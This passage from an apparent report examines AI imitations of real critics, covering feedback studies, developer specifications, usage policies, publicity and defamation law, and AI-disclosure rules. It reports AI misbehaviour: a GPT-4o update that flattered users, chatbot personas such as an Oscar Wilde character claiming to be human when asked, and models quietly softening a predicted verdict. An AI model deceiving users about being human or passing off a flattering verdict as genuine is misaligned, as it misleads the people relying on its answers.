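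*Artly* (Rajabli, Wiethoff and Zhang, 2026) cites two studies in which AI did not improve people's performance at generating varied ideas. Participants in one of them still found it helpful for inspiration. A novelist who feels full of ideas after a Pask review may likewise have enjoyed it without being helped by it.

### What professionals want from AI feedback

Writing teachers have firm views on how to combine praise and criticism. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (Liu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents Writor, an AI tool built on the principles of university writing centres, where tutors help students improve their own drafts. Writor gives praise and criticism in a positive tone, asks questions, and is designed to avoid writing text that students could paste in.

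Thirty writing teachers, tutors and AI researchers tried it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its balance of praise and criticism 3.84, the highest of its ratings for feedback quality, but its overall helpfulness only 3.00. Its lowest rating was for specificity. Most of those who compared it with other sources thought it better than ordinary chatbots and worse than a human tutor or teacher, but they relied on their general impressions of those sources rather than on feedback on the same text.

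The gap between the two scores suggests that a review can be well balanced and still not help much. One teacher valued praise that identifies what is good about a passage, because students can then repeat it. The tactful reply's "it shows" is too vague by that standard. But the study had no student participants or control group, so it can't show whether the feedback that professionals approve of improves writing.

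A writing-centre tutor would also object that both the harsh and tactful replies tell the novelist what to do. The tutor might instead ask, "Where does the story begin for someone who doesn't know this family?" A student who works out the answer may learn more than one who hears it from Pask. But a novelist who wants to know whether to send the chapter to agents would still have no answer.

In Rajabli and colleagues' study, 38 digital artists tried Artly, an AI tool that comments on drawings, on their own unfinished work. Most found it helpful for spotting weaknesses, but the most proficient said its comments lacked depth and detail. The lead researcher, an artist with a large online following, recruited the participants through his own network, so they may have been well disposed towards his tool.

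Artly also softens its criticism through its layout. The first screen summarises only the positive aspects of a drawing, and the user has to open each category to find the areas to improve. Even if everything on that screen is true, an artist who stops there gets a kinder verdict than one who reads on. A Pask review that put her objections behind a button would have the same effect.

### Guessing who needs gentleness

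A model could in principle be blunt with people who like bluntness and gentle with the rest. To do this, it would need to predict how a particular learner will rate a piece of feedback, which Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) tested in *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* They used ratings from 321 first-year high-school pupils in Japan, who had answered biology questions and judged AI-written feedback on criteria such as clarity. Some of the feedback was designed to be encouraging, and some to be thorough or to give concrete steps.

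Without examples of a pupil's earlier ratings, many of the six models' predictions correlated at only about 0.1 with that pupil's real ratings. Six examples improved every model's predictions. The highest correlation was 0.48, from Gemini 3.5 Flash when it was also given the pupil's personality questionnaire. The models tended to overrate feedback that was very detailed or full of symbols.

So softening Pask on the assumption that this novelist would prefer it is mostly guesswork. The model would do better to ask, or to offer a short sample in two tones and let the novelist choose. Even a perfect prediction would only identify the feedback the novelist would rate highly, which may not be the feedback that would improve the book.

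### Clones of teachers and figures from history

Some teaching tools already speak in a real person's name. *Generative Lecture* (Jo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adds an AI clone of the lecturer to a recorded lecture. When a student asks a question, the clone answers in the lecturer's voice and likeness, using newly generated slides. Twelve students tried it on lectures about deep learning and particle physics, and they were less frustrated and more engaged than with an ordinary video that had quizzes and access to ChatGPT.

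Jo and colleagues also interviewed five university instructors. The instructors thought the system could save work and elicit honest feedback about their lectures, but they worried about whether they could trust a clone to speak for them. The use that worried them is relatively safe, because students can check an explanation of physics for themselves, as they could with the imitation Feynman lecture. A clone that judged students' essays would also affect people the lecturer has to deal with. A student whose essay the clone had praised could reasonably ask why the lecturer then gave it a low mark.

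Softening can also misrepresent historical figures. Suppose a history teacher has pupils question a chatbot playing a slave owner. In laboratory tests, models play egoists and villains worse than good characters, so the slave owner might come out milder than he was, perhaps with regrets he never expressed. Pupils would then learn something false about how people defended slavery, which is the subject of the lesson. The teacher has good reason to stop the character from abusing a pupil personally, but the model can prevent that by changing whom he addresses and how, without changing what he believed.

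Readers can check an imitation of the slave owner against his letters and speeches. There is no such record of Pask's opinion of the novelist's chapter, so it is harder to tell if the AI has softened it.

### Differences between a pupil and the novelist

The pupils in Yeager and colleagues' study had to write the essay and would see the same teacher the next day. If the researchers' explanation is right, the note worked by repairing the pupils' relationship with that teacher. The novelist has no relationship with Pask and chose her as a critic, so mistrust of Pask's motives is probably not the main obstacle. Doubt about the imitation is more likely to be. A novelist who dislikes the verdict can decide that the chatbot was only acting severe because somebody asked it to, and a note about high standards would not resolve that doubt. Quoting the lines Pask objects to might, because the novelist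 can then judge the objection directly.

The writer's experience matters too. An author with six published novels may only need to hear that the story starts on the last page, and may find an assurance patronising. Such an author would probably complain first about shallow comments, as the most skilled users of Artly did. A beginner may not know how to act on Pask's two objections, and an example of dialogue that leaves something unsaid could help more than any change of tone.

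The largest difference is the purpose of the feedback. The experiments measured whether people revised their work and how good the revision was, so motivation was an obvious benefit. Someone deciding whether to leave a job to write full-time, or whether to abandon a book after five years, needs an accurate estimate of their prospects. Encouragement that keeps them writing helps only if continuing is a good idea, which the classroom experiments didn't test.

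Pask's verdict on one chapter can't settle whether the novelist should give up writing either. In saying "Bin it and start when the brother knocks", Pask rejects eleven pages but implies that there will be more. If the novelist then asks whether to give up writing and the model answers yes in character, it is guessing Pask's opinion of a person's future, with almost nothing to base the guess on. When the novelist asks that, the model should drop the character and say so.

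A direct experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could give several hundred writers a harsh, tactful or flattering review of the same kind of draft. Every review would carry the name of a critic who had agreed to take part and had supplied the real verdicts. Editors who didn't know which review each writer had received would then mark the next drafts. The researchers would also have to count the writers who never produced one. In the second year of Yeager and colleagues' experiment, 9 of the 44 pupils handed in no revision even though their teachers required it, and the main comparison of marks left them out. The share could be much higher among unpaid novelists, and a harsh review might appear to improve writing only because discouraged writers had dropped out.

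## Company rules and laws on impersonation and disclosure

Company rules and laws also apply to the chatbot that plays Pask. Developers publish documents describing how their models should behave and what customers may do with them, while courts and legislatures limit how anyone may use a real person's name. The developers' documents mostly protect the novelist's interest in an honest answer, while the law protects Pask and can apply even when the answer is right.

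### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

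Faithfulness to intent favours giving Pask's probable verdict, because the novelist asked for it. Honesty requires the model to admit that it is guessing. Care supports tact towards a beginner and, because Pask is also affected, some caution about attributing words to her. None of these values supports the flattering reply, but they don't settle whether the reply should be harsh or tactful. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the update also drops most of the Spec's rules on style. The model therefore has more room to choose its tone.

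In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An AI asked for a living critic's opinion of a stranger's chapter faces one of those difficult cases.

The older versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* explain more precisely which rules a request can relax. In the February 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a user could override a "guideline" by implication, so asking for a realistic pirate permitted swearing. Only an explicit instruction could override a stronger "user-level" rule. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" were both user-level rules. Under this system, the novelist could get Pask's sharp tone just by naming her,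 but would have to ask explicitly for flattery.

Under the same version, a user could override the rule against lying by asking for role-play, but a developer couldn't instruct the model to lie to users. A user who asks for Pask permits the lies the role needs, such as the claim that she threw three books across the room, but not a changed verdict. A company that sold Pask reviews and secretly told the model to please its customers couldn't rely on the role-play exception.

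The answer is slightly different for teenagers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarise principles the company added in December 2025 for users aged 13 to 17. These prohibit violent or sexualised role-play and require the model to treat teenagers with respect. The summary does not rule out severe criticism, so the model could still tell a fifteen-year-old novelist that the chapter fails, preferably without the line about the diaries.

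OpenAI's written rules don't guarantee how its models behave. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow such rules, gives the example of a GPT-4o update that flattered users even though OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI has since published its own compliance tests, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026).

On the day of the October update, OpenAI also adjusted GPT-6 in ChatGPT to use less flattering language. According to the release notes copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the change applied to free users, subscribers on the cheap Go plan and people who hadn't signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the model that takes over when they reach their message limit. Two novelists could therefore send ChatGPT the same chapter under the same Spec and get reviews from differently adjusted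 models.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, and role-play that the user has set up doesn't count as lying. Claude may choose what to emphasise and frame it with compassion, but it should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Users may also ask for blunt or harsh feedback.

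The tactful reply fits these rules well. The harsh one fits if asking for Pask counts as asking for harshness, which seems reasonable because she is known for severity. The flattering reply is harder to justify, even though the exemption for role-play might seem to cover it. Under the constitution, Claude also should not pass off a watered-down result as the real thing, and a model that can predict Pask's verdict but quietly writes a kinder one is doing roughly that.

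Neither company explains how to weigh Pask's interests against the novelist's. If the novelist wants the full insult for a private laugh but Pask would hate a machine insulting beginners in her name, the model has to decide whose wishes matter more.

### Rules for customers

Separate usage policies bind the people and companies that use the models. Google's December 2024 policy prohibits impersonating a person, living or dead, if the user doesn't disclose it and means to deceive. OpenAI's October 2025 policies prohibit using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires companies that build consumer chatbots on Claude to tell users that they are talking to an AI.

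The novelist's private request seems to satisfy all three, because the review's only reader knows where it came from. Quoting "An assured debut" as Pask's opinion in a letter to an agent would break Google's rule and probably OpenAI's. A product like Expert Review is harder to judge. Expert Review carried a disclaimer that many customers might not have read, and Google's rule depends on whether the company meant to deceive them.

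These policies restrict deception about who is speaking. They don't require an imitation to be accurate, so a company could label its imitation of Pask as an AI, have it praise every manuscript, and still comply.

### Angwin v. Superhuman

Julia Angwin, one of the reporters whose names appeared in Expert Review, sued Grammarly's owner in a federal court in New York on 11 March 2026. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) is on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name the tool used without consent, which she estimates at hundreds of people or more. It makes four claims:

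| Claim | What Angwin has to show |
|---|---|
| California common law | Superhuman used her identity to its own advantage, without her consent, and injured her |
| California Civil Code, section 3344 | It knowingly used her name on a product, or to advertise or sell one, without prior consent |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | It used a living person's name for advertising or trade, within the state, without written consent |
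| Unjust enrichment | It profited at her expense, and letting it keep the money would be unfair |

Angwin could win on any of these even if the tool had given excellent advice. The complaint also addresses the quality of the advice, alleging that Superhuman used her published work to infer what she would recommend and that she might disagree with the result entirely. A customer who followed the advice and got a bad mark at school or a poor evaluation at work might blame her for it.

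Pask would run the same risk of blame whether her imitation was too kind or too harsh. In Angwin's case, that risk helps to show injury, along with her lost pay and loss of control over her name. Her objection, quoted in LegalReader, to a company "selling an imposter version of my hard-earned expertise" would also apply to an accurate imitation.

The case is before Judge John G. Koeltl. AllMind, a market-news site, reports that Superhuman's chief executive called the claims "without merit" and planned to fight them. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists only one story on the case, about the filing in March. No ruling seems to have followed, so the claims remain allegations.

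The California claims may face an early challenge. *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (Schneider, 2026) notes that most courts apply the law of the state where the named person lives, and Angwin lives in New York. Her lawyers emphasise that Superhuman is headquartered in California and allege that it built the tool there.

### Consent and commercial use

The right of publicity is a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. If a company sold "Pask Reviews" for $12 a month without Pask's permission, it couldn't defend itself by showing that its imitation matched her verdict on every manuscript in a test. That accuracy might even increase her losses, because a writer who can buy a perfect imitation has less reason to pay Pask for a reading. If she had instead signed a contract for a clone that praised everything, its leniency wouldn't violate her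 right of publicity, although customers might have a complaint about false advertising.

The limits on the right vary by state. New York's statute generally doesn't cover news, commentary, satire or creative work, but according to Schneider, anyone whose use does count as advertising or trade must get written consent or face liability. California courts protect uses that add significant creative elements to a person's identity. In the leading case, from 2001, an artist who sold T-shirts with charcoal drawings of the Three Stooges lost because the drawings were conventional likenesses.

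That test is hard to reconcile with persona fidelity. A sketch in which Pask reviews the telephone directory might count as creative, while an accurate review in her usual manner is closer to the drawing on the T-shirt. But getting Pask's opinion wrong isn't a creative contribution, so mistakes don't help an imitation pass the test.

Courts have allowed some similar claims about AI to proceed. Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext* recounts how a federal judge in California refused in 2023 to dismiss a former reality-show contestant's claim over a face-swapping app. In 2025 the court now hearing Angwin's case let actors pursue claims against a company that had cloned their voices. These rulings only allowed the claims to continue, and they concerned faces and voices, whereas Expert Review used names and written advice.

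The novelist isn't using Pask's name commercially by typing it into a chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot makes money, but it hasn't advertised her or put her on a list. Its reply is much less clearly a commercial use of her name than a product called "Pask Reviews" would be.

Removing Pask's name from such a product might not be enough. Schneider warns that courts have also acted against uses that unmistakably evoke a particular person without naming them. A company that applied Pask's published standards in a neutral voice would face less legal risk than one that kept her jokes and called the reviewer Maureen.

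A disclaimer may not be enough either, because courts consider the overall commercial impression. New York requires written consent, and telling customers that Pask wasn't involved doesn't meet that requirement. Schneider adds that Grammarly was sued despite a buried disclaimer, but this is weaker evidence because anyone can file a lawsuit.

Newer laws focus on copied voices and faces. Tennessee passed an act against AI voice clones in 2024, and New York expanded its law on digital replicas of dead performers in December 2025. The NO FAKES bill, which would create a federal right against unauthorised replicas, failed to pass in the Congress that ended in January 2025. Its sponsors reintroduced it that April, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law before then. The bill covers realistic copies of a person's voice or visual likeness, so it would apply to a video double of Pask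 reading out a review but not to the same review as text.

### When an invented verdict is defamatory

Defamation law, unlike the right of publicity, depends on whether a statement is false. In the United States, the person suing generally has to show that the speaker made a false statement of fact about them to a third party, was at fault in doing so, and harmed their reputation. A public figure must also prove "actual malice", which means the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A critic as well known as Pask would probably count as a public figure, at least for statements about her criticism.

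The false fact about Pask would be that she said "Two people read their diaries aloud". In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a psychoanalyst sued over quotations that he said a journalist had made up. The Supreme Court said that a fabricated quotation can harm someone by attributing a false claim to them, or by making them appear to have said something that suggests a bad trait or an attitude they don't hold. Pask might look cruel if she appeared to have said those words to a beginner about a story of bereavement.

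However, Pask is already known for severity, so one more cutting remark may do her reputation little harm. Praise for a bad chapter could do more, if it made readers think that she had lost her judgment or sold her approval. Words that suggest professional misconduct would do the most damage. Expert Review used Angwin's name on advice to open an article with an invented patient. Such advice would hurt an investigative reporter's reputation far more than bluntness would hurt a critic's.

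Context can remove the falsehood, since a novelist who knows that a model wrote the review doesn't believe that Pask said it. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case where a journalist had received ChatGPT output falsely stating that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. One reason was that the journalist had seen warnings about errors and didn't take the output as fact.

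The risk grows if the novelist posts the review outside the chat as "what Doreen Pask said about my chapter", because readers have no warning that an AI wrote it. The novelist, who knows the attribution is false, is the obvious person to sue. Proving that the AI company acted with actual malice would be harder, because nobody there wrote or read the sentence. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses a new theory of how to prove actual malice, which comes from the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over statements by its AI tools.

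The novelist has a weaker case than Pask. A review that only the novelist reads hasn't reached a third party, and "this chapter fails" is an opinion anyway. In 1994 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by the author Dan Moldea over a newspaper review that accused his book of "sloppy journalism", because the book could reasonably support that reading. Much the same reasoning protects a model's statement, made as Pask, that the dialogue explains too much, at least if the chapter contains the dialogue being criticized.

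If a model is told to be harsh and generates a false statement that the novelist copied ten pages from another book, and an agent reads it, the novelist might well have a legal claim. A complaint about sentimental letters that aren't in the chapter would also be false, but it would hardly damage anyone's reputation.

English law has a defence of honest opinion, which fails if the claimant shows that the defendant didn't hold the opinion. A newspaper can defend Pask's reviews because Pask means them, but when a program generates a verdict in her name, it is hard to identify anyone who held that opinion.

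### An Oscar Wilde who said he was human

Laws written for chatbots mostly deal with a simpler deception, letting people think that a human is typing. On 7 November 2026 Andelka Phillips, a legal scholar at the University of Leicester, asked an Oscar Wilde persona on Character.AI whether it was human. Phillips quotes the reply in *The Ticker Tape*: "I am quite human, I assure you". The persona then claimed to feel pain, joy and a desire for better champagne.

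Phillips asked six other chatbots on companion services similar questions that month. Four also claimed to be human, though one said "mostly", and two said they weren't. One of the four described itself as "fully flesh and blood". These are single conversations, so they don't show how often such services give false answers.

The Wilde reply is a good performance, since Wilde would never have called himself a language model. He died in 1900, so few people would think they had reached him. But a lonely or very young user might still believe that a living person was playing him, and could ask "are you human?" to find out. The persona answered as though the question were part of the game. The danger is greater with Pask, because a novelist could plausibly believe that a living critic, or someone in her office, was replying.

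Anthropic's constitution says Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. If Claude is playing Pask and a novelist asks where Pask buys her hats, Claude can answer in character. But if the novelist asks whether the real Pask is reading, Claude should say that she isn't and that it is an AI.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. It may not be obvious on a site that sells critics' opinions under their names, as it is to someone who opens ChatGPT.

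American rules vary by state and by type of service. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to disclose that they are artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. New York requires AI companions to give such a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one. In Utah, a business that uses a chatbot to deal with consumers must say so when someone clearly asks. A tool that only reviews manuscripts probably isn't a companion, so the California and New York laws might not cover it.

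### Four things the novelist might not know

Knowing that an AI wrote the review leaves the novelist ignorant of a good deal. A complete notice might read: "I am an AI. Doreen Pask took no part in this. The verdict is my guess, based on her published reviews, and I have made it gentler than I think she would." Different rules cover its four parts:

| What the notice discloses | Company rules | Laws |
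|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the review | Anthropic requires it for consumer chatbots and has Claude confirm it when sincerely asked | The EU's AI Act; state laws such as those of California, New York and Utah, for some services |
| Pask took no part | Google prohibits undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive; OpenAI prohibits confusing uses of a likeness without consent | No specific duty in the laws above, though general laws against deceptive selling can apply |
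| The verdict is a guess | OpenAI and Anthropic both expect models to be truthful about uncertainty | No specific duty in the laws above |
| The model has softened it | Anthropic's constitution rules out passing off a watered-down answer as the full one; OpenAI's 2025 Spec ruled out misleading omissions | No specific duty in the laws above |

The law is strictest about disclosing that the novelist is talking to an AI, which is the fact the novelist is most likely to know already. The novelist can't tell how reliable the model's guess at the expert's verdict is or whether the model has softened it, and only the developers' own rules cover those.

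The companies' rules on uncertainty are also easy to satisfy with a disclaimer that helps nobody, such as "This may not reflect the views of the real person," which is true of every imitation. A company that had compared its imitation with Pask's own ratings could write something more useful, such as "On twenty test manuscripts, this imitation gave a star more than Pask did, on average." The novelist would then know how much to discount the praise.

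A notice that the model has softened its reply should be just as precise. If the model writes "I have toned down the wording", the novelist can trust the verdict and expect ruder language from Pask. "I have been more encouraging than Pask would be" could mean that the verdict itself has changed, and if it has, the model should also give Pask's probable verdict.

### Whether people notice, and whether it helps

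Readers routinely miss notices in long documents. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, had 543 students sign up for an invented social network whose terms of service required them to hand over their first-born child. About 98% missed the clause. Readers will probably miss a disclaimer on a support page, where Superhuman put one of its own, nearly as often.

People do react to a notice they can't miss. *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), by Luo, Tong and colleagues, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Revealing at the start that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by about 80%. This gives companies a commercial reason to make such notices easy to miss, although someone who chose to use an AI reviewer would presumably be less put off than someone answering a sales call.

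People can believe a disclosure notice and still be persuaded by the message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, with a label attributing it to an AI, a label attributing it to a human expert, or no label. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much the argument changed people's minds.

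An argument can be sound whoever wrote it, so that result isn't a worry in itself. The novelist can likewise check the objection that the brother arrives late by looking at the page. But a verdict without reasons in Pask's name persuades mainly through her authority, so the problem would remain if people believed the label but didn't act on it.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested something closer to this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. Participants watched a fake video of a person confessing to wrongdoing. Even after a specific warning that the video was fake, many still relied on it when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. A novelist who reads "An assured debut" under Pask's name might likewise accept that Pask never wrote it and still feel that Pask approves.

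These experiments tested notices about where a message came from, not whether a notice such as "this verdict is a guess" or "I have softened this" makes people trust a review less. A video of a confession is also more vivid than a paragraph of criticism.

The position of a notice also matters when the novelist copies the review into an email to a friend or an agent, because a label in the side panel isn't copied with it. A sentence inside the review, such as "Pask hasn't read this, but going by her reviews she would probably call it a failure", stays in the text unless the novelist deletes it.
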